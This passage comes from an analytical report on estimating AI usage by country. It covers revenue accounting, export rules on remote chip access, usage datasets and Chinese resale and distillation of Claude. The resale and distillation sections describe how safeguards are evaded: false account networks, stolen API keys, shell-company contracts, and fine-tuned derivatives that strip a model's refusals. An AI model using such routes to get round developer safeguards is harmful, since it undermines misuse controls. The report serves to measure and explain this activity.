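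An analyst who divided each company's revenue by the same price per token would therefore count all of the cloud customer's Claude tokens but only a fifth of its OpenAI tokens. Epoch reports that a renegotiation in April 2026 ended OpenAI's share of the revenue from Microsoft-hosted use, so the analyst would now count none of those OpenAI tokens. A fall in OpenAI's revenue at that point could result from the new contract even if use of the models did not change. The power and spending figures probably leave out the same use, so an estimate now needs separate evidence from Microsoft.

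The size of this missing piece is hard to establish. Semafor quotes a source who said that OpenAI's annualised revenue would rise by up to $8 billion if it counted cloud sales in full. If that $8 billion is the four-fifths it doesn't count, customers were spending up to $10 billion a year on OpenAI's models through its partners. But Epoch attributes to OpenAI a claim that Anthropic's $30 billion would shrink by $8 billion under OpenAI's rules. Both accounts could be correct, but one may have confused the two figures, so the $10 billion is only a rough guide.

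Estimates of the effect on Anthropic also go out of date. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source who said that subtracting the clouds' fees would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. That range fits 2025, when the fees were just under 8% of revenue, but they were probably closer to 17% in the first half of 2026. Axios used the 6% to 10% range to calculate that Anthropic, at $65 billion a year, would still be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead of OpenAI at $40 billion. If the fees were 17% of revenue, the lead would be about $14 billion.

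Mistaking annualised revenue for actual revenue causes another error. Companies calculate annualised revenue by scaling up a recent period, typically four weeks, to a full year, so it measures the current pace of sales rather than the past year's total. Sacra's figures put Anthropic's actual revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 at about $35 billion. Treating the annualised $65 billion as the past year's sales would nearly double the estimate of tokens sold.

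### Revenue, tokens and useful work

Even accurate revenue figures are a poor guide to token volume when prices change. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through both lower prices and better efficiency. A customer who switches and keeps the same budget can therefore complete about 67% more tasks. Their token use would also rise by about 67% if the whole saving came from lower prices, but wouldn't change if it all came from using fewer tokens per task. Anthropic's figure doesn't separate the two effects.

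Caching lowers the average price of a token even when list prices stay the same, because developers usually charge much less for cached text than for new text. Suppose new text costs $5 per million tokens and cached text costs 50 cents. If 85% of the tokens come from the cache, roughly the proportion for agents on OpenRouter, the average price is $1.18 per million. An analyst who divided revenue by the $5 price would count less than a quarter of the tokens. But the full count overstates the work done, because a programming agent may send the same files to the model again at every step.

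Longer reasoning also raises the token count. Many models now write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and the customer normally pays for it. If a question that once took 500 tokens takes 5,000, volume rises tenfold and revenue may rise with it, but the customer still gets one answer, which may or may not be better. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* described customers using more tokens per task and running more agents, which suggests that some of Anthropic's growth came from these changes rather than from more tasks.

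Anthropic's accounts show how wide the resulting uncertainty is. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. If the average price per token stayed the same, volume also grew about 14-fold, and the cost of serving each token fell by 83%. If the cost of serving each token stayed the same, volume grew only 2.3-fold and the average price rose sixfold. The first assumption seems much closer to the truth, given the efficiency gains Anthropic reports, but neither is likely to be exactly right.

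Estimating computing directly from revenue is no more reliable, because revenue per dollar of computing can change quickly. Anthropic earned 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue in the later quarter was $11.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Applying the 2025 ratio to that revenue would put computing spending at $29 billion, but the actual figure was about $5.6 billion.

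## Assigning access to countries

The estimates so far each cover either one company or the whole world. Dividing them among countries requires a test of which country each use belongs to. There are six plausible tests, and governments and companies already use several of them.

### One customer, six countries

Suppose a logistics company is registered in Singapore, has a parent company headquartered in Shenzhen, China, and pays its bills through a finance office in London. One of its engineers, an Indian citizen working in Hanoi, sends a question to an American developer's model, which runs in a data centre in Japan.

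| Test | Answer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's location | Vietnam | Internet (IP) address | A private network can disguise it |
| User's nationality | India | Passport or employer's records | Most services have no reason to collect it |
| Billing address | United Kingdom | Invoice or payment card | Shows only who pays |
| Customer's place of registration | Singapore | Company register | A company can register far from its staff |
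| Parent's headquarters | China | Ownership records | May require tracing several layers of owners |
| Server's location | Japan | Host's routing records | Can change between requests |

All six answers are correct, but mixing them produces errors. If the company has 60 engineers in Hanoi and 40 in Singapore, a count by location gives Vietnam 60 users and Singapore 40. A count by registration gives Singapore all 100, and a count by the parent's headquarters gives China all 100. An estimator who took Singapore's total from a count by registration and China's from a count by headquarters would count every engineer twice.

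Which test to use depends on the question. The user's location matters most in determining which police force could investigate a fraud, and the server's location matters most in determining which government could seize the machines. The parent company's headquarters better indicates which country's companies gain from a model. Nationality matters mainly when a law refers to it, as in a US order that barred foreign nationals from certain models.

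Recording several countries for each customer, such as the user's location and the parent company's headquarters, is safer than choosing one at the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, took this approach in a January 2026 rule on chip licences. Applicants had to list remote users located in China, Russia or six other places, and also users anywhere whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one of them. A list based on location alone would have missed, for example, an engineer in Hanoi working for a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

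### The Singapore subsidiaries

On 9 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had sold AI services to Singapore units of three Chinese companies, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI and Google both confirmed it. All three parent companies were on the Pentagon's "1260H" list, which names companies that the US government accuses of links to China's military. Alibaba was challenging its listing in a US court as "arbitrary and capricious", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*.

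The sales were legal because US export controls applied to particular organisations and places, and Singapore was not a restricted place. The government had placed limits on access to a few named models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but it had not generally banned companies with Chinese headquarters from using advanced AI software. As Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) explained, the rules did not broadly cover the overseas subsidiaries of listed companies. The Pentagon's list did not make the sales illegal either.

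OpenAI said it blocked use from inside China but allowed some Chinese-owned companies to use its tools in countries where it could enforce safeguards and watch for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It said "we don't think nationality alone should decide access" and that it wanted AI shaped by democratic values to spread more widely than AI from authoritarian governments, according to 최, in *오픈AI·구글, 美 국방부 블랙리스트 中 기업에 AI 모델 판매*. But in June, OpenAI had cut off API access for users linked to Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation.

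Google said it offered its services in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation. It conceded that limiting where it sells could not by itself prevent distillation.

Anthropic had the strictest policy of the three. Since September 2025 it has refused service to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. The logistics company would therefore be barred from Claude even if all its engineers worked in Singapore. In the week before the Financial Times report, Anthropic also closed a gap that some Chinese companies had used to get around the restriction. But a company with 45% Chinese ownership could still pass, and the seller has to find out who owns each customer to apply the rule.

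Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, argued that nobody should supply the most advanced models to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. He accused the Trump administration of talking about beating China while leaving export controls unused. Constantin (2026) took a similar view in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* and treated the legality of the sales as the problem.

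OpenAI's remark about nationality doesn't fully answer McGuire, because his objection is about who controls the customer, and a Chinese-owned company in Singapore may employ people of any nationality. The suspension of Alibaba's users partly supports both sides, since it suggests that a seller can detect suspicious use by a customer it knows, but may do so only after the customer has obtained many of the model's outputs.

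An estimate can count these sales under Singapore, where the customers are registered, or under China, where they are headquartered. Moving them from one country's total to the other's requires the sales volume for each customer, which probably only the sellers have.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

The Singapore case concerned access to models, which is different from access to chips. A customer using a model gets its answers under the developer's safeguards. A company that rents chips can train its own model or run a downloaded one without any developer seeing what it does. A country estimate should separate the two because the law treats them differently.

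US law already applied a headquarters test to chips. From October 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule didn't expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips rented time on them abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. A count by server location would assign all of those chips to Southeast Asia, including those Chinese companies were using.

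The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies the headquarters test to rented computing power. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5". The group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI, which affects searches of its text.

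The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025 is almost 1,600 times the threshold, so the rule covers services with far less computing power than a frontier developer has.

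An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting chips between sites, because the rule adds together linked data centres that share work as a single system. The rule is less clear on whether chips rented by different customers are also added together. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from one data centre, they exceed the threshold together but not individually. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) treats whether to combine customers as an open question.

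The rule covers data centres abroad, whether foreign-owned or operated by US companies, including chips installed before the rule existed. If a data centre later starts to provide restricted access, its owner or operator needs a licence even though the chips never move. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, is exempt if someone reports the arrangement to the bureau.

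A supplier also has to ask the data centre how it checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the supplier knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the bureau confirmed this deadline in guidance on 1 December. AnJie Broad points out that the operator must have the licence by that date, so a pending application would not be enough.

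Under this rule, the logistics company could keep sending ordinary questions to a model. If the company wanted to rent 1,000 H100s in Japan, the supplier or the data centre would need a licence. The bureau also removed an earlier control on exporting model weights (a model's trained parameters), which it had never enforced.

But a rule about chips may also apply when a developer sells access to models. Holland & Knight quotes an explanatory passage that extends the requirement to a data centre whose customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". Under that wording, if a developer rents an overseas data centre and serves a Chinese-owned customer from it, the chips there could fall under the rule if the volume is large enough. The same sale from a data centre in the United States would involve no export of chips. The server's location could therefore decide whether the rule applies, even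 though the rule's main test is where the parent company is headquartered.

Lawyers also disagree about what was legal before November. The bureau maintains that the 2023 rule already covered a data centre if a restricted company remotely used more than half of its computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service was outside the export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which has not become law. An estimate of past access should therefore label this use "legal status disputed" rather than count it as official or unofficial access.

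The rule could change the country figures within months. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, said Moonshot and Alibaba relied more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to those data centres.

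### What the OECD's cloud survey counts

*The geography of AI compute* reports a 2023 pilot survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of where six large cloud providers offer AI chips. The providers had 187 cloud regions in 39 economies. Thirteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had public cloud chips suitable for training advanced models, four more had chips suitable only for running them, and the rest had neither.

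The survey now uses a program to query each provider's public API for the chips offered in each availability zone, a subdivision of a cloud region that may contain one or more data centres. The researchers sort chips into four tiers, from those that can train models to those that are no use for AI, and give each zone the tier of its best chip. A country's score is the share of its zones in each tier.

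This method measures whether a type of chip is available, but not how many there are. A zone with eight H100s gets the same rating as one with 80,000. A country with two zones, both in the top tier, scores 100%, while a country with ten zones, five of them in the top tier, scores 50%, even if it has a hundred times as many chips. The top tier includes both the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, and the much faster B300, so zones in that tier may also differ greatly in the quality of their chips.

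The OECD says its survey is limited in how well it can measure the quantity of compute, because providers do not publish detailed capacity through their APIs. The current survey covers seven providers and does not yet include Oracle, CoreWeave or Huawei. It also leaves out private clusters, where a developer may do most of its training.

Model catalogues have the same limitation. AWS's listing of Fable 5 for São Paulo, for example, doesn't show whether any chips in Brazil run the model or how many Brazilians use it.

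The November rule will produce some of the missing numbers. Suppliers that use an exemption for US-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil must send the bureau monthly reports on the chips' quantity, computing power and destination, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The reports go to the government, so outside estimators may never see them.

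### Country figures for use

Four datasets compare AI use across countries. They mostly rely on the user's apparent location, so the Singapore subsidiaries would count towards Singapore if they appeared at all. The figures below cover 2024 and 2025 and are more useful for showing how the methods differ than for estimating current use, which requires the newest edition of each series.

Anthropic's Economic Index uses IP addresses to assign conversations with Claude to countries. It divides each country's share of use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means that use is in proportion to population. In the September 2025 edition, Israel scored 7.0, Singapore 4.6, the United States 3.6 and India 0.27. Although India's use was low relative to its population, it had the second-largest share of total use, at 7.2%, behind the United States at 21.6%. Misuse estimates usually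 require total use rather than use per person.

Microsoft's AI diffusion reports estimate the share of working-age people who use any generative AI product. The company adjusts usage data from its own software for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. For the second half of 2025, it estimated 64% for the United Arab Emirates, 61% for Singapore and 28% for the United States, which ranked 24th. Anthropic's index puts the United States much higher, partly because it counts conversations, so a small number of heavy users can raise a country's score. Microsoft's figures probably depend most on these adjustments in countries where people mainly go online by phone, because its software records less of their activity.

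OpenAI's main usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers consumer accounts but not business plans. OpenAI reported that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. The lowest-income countries started from a low base, so they were not necessarily adding more users.

World Bank researchers used estimates of web traffic, which cover many companies' services. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2024) found that middle-income economies produced more than half of the visits to the 40 most popular tools in March 2024, and low-income economies less than 1%. Later World Bank work estimated that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The upper-middle-income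 group includes China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, so 5.8% is a poor measure of that group's overall AI use. Traffic estimates can also miss use through apps and APIs.

Data from a single company can rank countries by AI use in the wrong order. Suppose that 10% of adults in one country use Claude and 30% use ChatGPT, while in another the figures are 5% and 50%. Claude's data would show twice as much adoption in the first country, even though a larger share of adults use AI in the second.

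Virtual private networks (VPNs) cause a different error, because they pass a user's traffic through a server that may be in another country, and the AI service receives that server's address instead of the user's. Suppose two million people in a country without official access use a model through VPNs, and a tenth of them connect through a small neighbour with four million adults and one million users of its own. The neighbour's apparent usage rate rises from 25% to 30%, while the VPN users' own country appears to have no users. The same 200,000 people would hardly change the figure for the United States.

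A company can remove traffic from known VPN addresses, which makes the figure for the country hosting the VPN server more accurate but leaves the VPN's users out altogether. A blank or a zero for China or Russia in a developer's data therefore means the developer doesn't offer its service there or has left the country out. To estimate actual use in those countries, a researcher needs surveys of residents or evidence from the sellers that supply them.

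## Access through resellers, false accounts and copied models

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers there do, and Anthropic records their customers' requests as coming from other countries. According to Anthropic, some Chinese developers also use false accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. Both kinds of access leave traces in Anthropic's logs, but running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model leaves none with its developer, so estimating that use requires other evidence.

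### The resale market

A reseller keeps a pool of Claude accounts and a server outside China. Customers send requests to the server, which passes them to Claude through one of the accounts and returns the answers. Chinese programmers call this kind of service a transfer station. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes a chain of separate businesses in which some merchants supply accounts in bulk, others run the servers, and smaller resellers buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so if Anthropic shuts down one business, its suppliers and customers can move to another.

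The buyers include students, professors, hobbyists, programmers, and companies that use Claude internally or build it into their products. The AI laboratories that Anthropic and the White House have complained about are a small share of the customers, though perhaps not of the volume.

Tokens that cost a dollar at Anthropic's prices often resell for about one yuan, or roughly 14 US cents. Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* mentions 93%, but that figure came from one contributor to an online forum.

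Resellers can charge so little because many of them pay little or nothing for access. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026) lists free credits for new accounts, $200-a-month subscriptions that dozens of people share, and accounts paid for with stolen cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that some resellers set up shell companies abroad that sign contracts with Anthropic or AWS. Each kind of access distorts the figures differently.

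| Kind of access | How it appears in the records | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Shared subscription | One paying customer | Too few people |
| Free credits | Many accounts with little or no revenue | Too many people; too few tokens if inferred from revenue |
| Stolen API key | Use by the key's owner | Wrong customer, and often the wrong country |
| Shell company's contract | An ordinary business customer of Anthropic or AWS | Wrong country |
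| Cheaper model sold as Claude | Nothing in Anthropic's records | Too much Claude use in surveys and resellers' own figures |

The evidence for the size of the market is weak. According to 안, The Information estimated in October 2026 that there were thousands to tens of thousands of resellers. DT Next, which relied on a Korean newspaper's account of the same article, gave only "tens of thousands". Without the lower end of the range, the estimate looks much firmer than it was.

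The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* opens with an office building in Haidian, a Beijing district full of universities and technology companies. According to one occupant, six of the building's about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. Even if this count is right, it is weak evidence about other buildings, because a reporter looking for resellers would naturally pick a place with a lot of them.

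Even with a better count of resellers, estimating their total customers would require knowing how many each one has. For example, 5,000 resellers with 20 customers each would serve 100,000 people, while 50,000 with 200 each would serve 10 million. Smaller resellers also buy from larger ones, so adding up every reseller's customers would count some people twice.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. In another case, Anthropic found that a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and neither is likely to be typical, so multiplying the two figures to get 240,000 customers for the large network would be unreliable.

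What the customers receive is uncertain too. 안 writes that German researchers audited 17 resellers, but the scores he gives match those of Zhang and colleagues, who identified 17 services and tested only three. Their results show that some resellers substitute other models, but not what share of the "Claude" sold in China is really Claude.

### Anthropic's counts of distillation

Some of the unofficial use comes from AI developers that want Claude's answers for distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 false accounts. In June, it attributed another 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Its September report covered seven developers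 and gave exchange counts for five of them.

The daily averages in this table are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Published | Developer | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated | Unknown |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated | Unknown |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | Unknown |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
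| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| September | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |

The totals cover periods of such different lengths that they can't be used to rank the developers. DeepSeek's total, which covers two weeks, is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. Those two weeks may have been DeepSeek's busiest. The two Alibaba figures overlap from May 1 to June 5, so adding them would count many exchanges twice.

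Accounts are also hard to add up because, according to Anthropic, some of those that Alibaba used carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too. The number of accounts is a poor guide to volume. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, while Moonshot sent about 30,000 customer requests a day through 5,380 accounts.

Anthropic doesn't define an exchange, but it is presumably one request and its answer. Not every exchange was a training example. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and said most of them were used to clean up material Zhipu had already collected.

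### Why more detections may not mean more activity

Free Press Journal took the September figures as a sign that the activity had grown substantially since February. That may be true, but the figures can't establish it, because they depend on how much Anthropic detects as well as on how much there is:

detected exchanges = actual exchanges × share detected

Suppose developers make 200 million exchanges in each of two periods. If Anthropic detects 10% in the first and 40% in the second, its count rises from 20 million to 80 million with no change in activity.

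The share detected probably changed in 2026. Anthropic strengthened its distillation classifiers alongside the launch of Fable 5 in June, midway through the May-to-July period. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to a particular organisation instead of only banning them one by one, which can raise a developer's total even when Anthropic had already detected the accounts. It named seven developers in September, up from three in February.

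The apparent trend in the Alibaba figures may partly reflect changes in how much traffic Anthropic could link to Alibaba. If both totals used the same definitions, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, or 2.2 million a day, more than three times the average in the June letter. But Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter, which would make the true rise smaller. Evasion may also have improved over the same months, which would make it larger.

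Only Anthropic has the lists needed to estimate the share of false accounts it has missed, which it could do by comparing two detection methods. Suppose one method flags 4,000 accounts, another flags 3,000, and 1,200 are on both lists. The second method found 30% of the accounts on the first list. If it finds 30% of all false accounts, there are 10,000 in total, of which the two methods together have found 5,800. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if accounts that are easy for one method to find are also easy for the other, which seems likely here.

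### One company's attributions

All of these numbers rest on Anthropic's own attributions. Anthropic says it identified the three developers in February with "high confidence" from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in the June letter it asked Congress to penalise them.

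Some outside evidence supports the general claim. 안 reports that three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a warning on 8 September. He also cites a report by The Information that China's internet regulator questioned all seven companies in Anthropic's report and then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. A regulator would be less likely to do this if it thought the whole story was invented, but its inquiry doesn't confirm any of the exchange counts. 안 discloses that he is a business partner of MiniMax, one of the seven.

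The accused companies have said little. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* says that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis". Alibaba had not replied to questions from the state-run Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. The article quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

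### Claude's answers under another name

One of the September allegations is relevant to counting users. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days, most of them to Claude Opus models, through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

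If the allegation is right, one question from a programmer in Shanghai could appear in three sets of figures. Moonshot would count a Kimi user in China, Anthropic would count a Claude request from Singapore, and a survey would record that the programmer uses Kimi. Anyone testing Kimi through Moonshot's service at the time might also have measured Claude's capability instead of Kimi's, a problem that testing a downloaded copy of Kimi would avoid.

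Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to some people who used its models through outside programming tools. Xiaomi instead answered its customers with its own model, saved the conversations and later ran them through Claude. Each question therefore led to requests to two models, but the customer received an answer only from Xiaomi's. An estimate of the volume of Claude use should include Xiaomi's requests to Claude, but a count of people should leave them out.

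Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are likewise a large volume of use by one organisation, and they are almost no help in estimating how many people in China use Claude.

### Moving use between countries

Anthropic's total already includes requests that resellers pass to Claude, so adding them again would count them twice. The estimator instead has to move each request from the country it appeared to come from to the country where the reseller's customer is.

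Suppose a developer handles 1,000 million requests in a month, and 40 million of them came from resellers' customers in China (all figures invented).

| Country | Requests as recorded | Correction | Corrected requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 100 million | −30 million | 70 million |
| Japan | 80 million | −10 million | 70 million |
| China | 0 | +40 million | 40 million |
| Elsewhere | 820 million | 0 | 820 million |
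| Total | 1,000 million | 0 | 1,000 million |

The rule holds for requests and tokens but not for people. If a dozen customers share one account, the developer counts one user, so the other eleven must be added to both the world total and China's. If the reseller secretly used another model, the request never reached Claude, so there is no Claude usage to move to China's total.

Analysts must also apply the correction to the right company's figures. Anthropic says that networks of false accounts spread their traffic across its own API and third-party cloud platforms. Subtracting all of that traffic from Anthropic's API figures would make them too low and leave the cloud platforms' figures too high.

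Some of the traffic that passes through Chinese companies comes from users outside China. Anthropic says that many of the conversations that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed into Claude came through routing services that are common in the United States and Europe. Counting by the user's location would put some of that use in the United States and Europe, while counting by the headquarters of the company that sent the requests would put all of it in China.

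It is hard to decide how much apparent use to reassign to other countries. Anthropic's attributed exchanges give a minimum, if its attributions are right. Apparent use in countries where resellers keep accounts gives a rough maximum. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. If Singapore's expected score, based on similar countries, were 4 and its recorded score were 5, up to a fifth of its apparent use might come from elsewhere. However, Microsoft's separate estimate that 61% of working-age people in Singapore use AI suggests that much of the country's Claude use is local, so attributing the whole excess to China would probably be a mistake.

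### Copies on other people's machines

Open-weight models have no developer's total to correct. The most common substitute is the download count on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. According to its documentation, Hugging Face counts requests for certain files in a model's folder, not people or completed copies. One example is the small configuration file that a program reads before loading the model.

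A hosting site's download count can overstate or understate how many people use a model. An automated software test that fetches the model every time it runs may add thousands of downloads in a month, while a company that downloads the model once and copies it to 1,000 machines adds only one. The count also misses downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and copies re-uploaded under another name are counted separately. Download figures are more useful for tracking one model over time than for estimating how many people use it, though a sudden jump may come from a single automated system.

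Many people who can download the largest models lack the hardware to run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Even heavily compressed, to half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 18 of them, not counting memory for the text it is processing. Hardly any individuals own that much hardware, so most people who use a model this large must reach it through a host.

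Hosted use of open-weight models is easier to measure in principle, because each host has logs and billing records. But many companies can host the same model without reporting anything to its developer. An estimator can ask the hosts for data or scale up from the traffic published by a routing service, though that service's customers may not be typical.

People can run smaller models on their own computers with Ollama, a free program. If the owner accidentally leaves Ollama open to the internet, anyone scanning for such servers can find it and list the models on it. In January 2026, researchers from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning.

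That number includes servers that appeared only briefly, so it isn't a count of those running on any one day. It may also count a machine more than once if its internet address changes. More importantly, a scan finds only the servers whose owners have left them open. Nobody has a good figure for what share of all Ollama servers these are. The total would be 1.75 million if they are 10% and 17.5 million if they are 1%. The scans are better evidence of which models people run, although owners who secure their servers may choose different ones. The scans don't show how much anyone uses the models.

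Derivatives of open-weight models also make the count harder. Developers and hobbyists often fine-tune these models, meaning they train them a little further on their own data, and publish the results under new names. Hugging Face links derivatives to their originals, but it relies on details that uploaders provide, so its lists miss private and undeclared derivatives. The lists also include many derivatives that nobody uses.

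Most derivatives don't need a separate row in the inventory, but those that change the safeguards do, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its abilities intact. If ten popular derivatives account for most of the downloads, an estimator will learn more from testing those ten than from counting the several hundred others.

### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a stronger model, the teacher, and trains a new model, the student, to give similar ones. The student is not an exact copy, because it learns from the teacher's answers and doesn't receive the teacher's parameters. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable because they show how to reach a result. The teacher can also grade the student's answers or write exercises for it, as Anthropic says Claude did for DeepSeek.

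Anthropic claims that the effects go well beyond the subjects in the collected answers. It says that in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training answers contained little about either. It also says it found large gains in programming and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these developers had collected. The report gives no measurements for these claims. Anthropic's claim that its safeguards don't transfer is easier to accept, because the classifiers that screen requests to Claude are separate programs. The distilled model's developer would have to build its own.

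It is much less clear how much distillation contributed to any particular rival model, and Kimi K3 is a disputed case. On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot introduced K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. He published no technical evidence, according to Sing Tao Headline's *Kimi K3｜白宫：月之暗面窃取美国AI模型 中方：停止诋毁抹黑* (2026), and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim baseless. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also pointed to the lack of evidence, and some cited K3's technical innovations.

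Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to do the research, distil the model, train it and release it. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported his joke that this would be a Guinness World Record. But AWS gives 9 June as Fable 5's launch date, before its suspension that month, so the gap may have been about five weeks. That is still very short for training a large model from scratch, but less of an obstacle to adding distilled answers in the last stages of training. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for much longer.

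Anthropic's September report doesn't settle the matter. It says that Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning to train its models, but that the forwarded requests went mainly to Opus. The only attempt to distil Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the safeguards.

K3 also identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, a finding The Insider attributes to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Training on Claude's answers could cause this, and so could training on web pages that quote Claude. If Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude at the time, some of the answers may have come from Claude. Repeating the test on a downloaded copy of K3 would rule out forwarding as the cause, but not the web pages.

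The most direct test of how Claude's answers affected K3 would be to train it with and without them and compare the results. Only Moonshot could do that, and it would be very expensive. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the effect, because a small set of well-chosen answers may improve a model more than millions of repetitive ones. The count also omits answers bought from others. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, which would not appear in SenseTime's own count.

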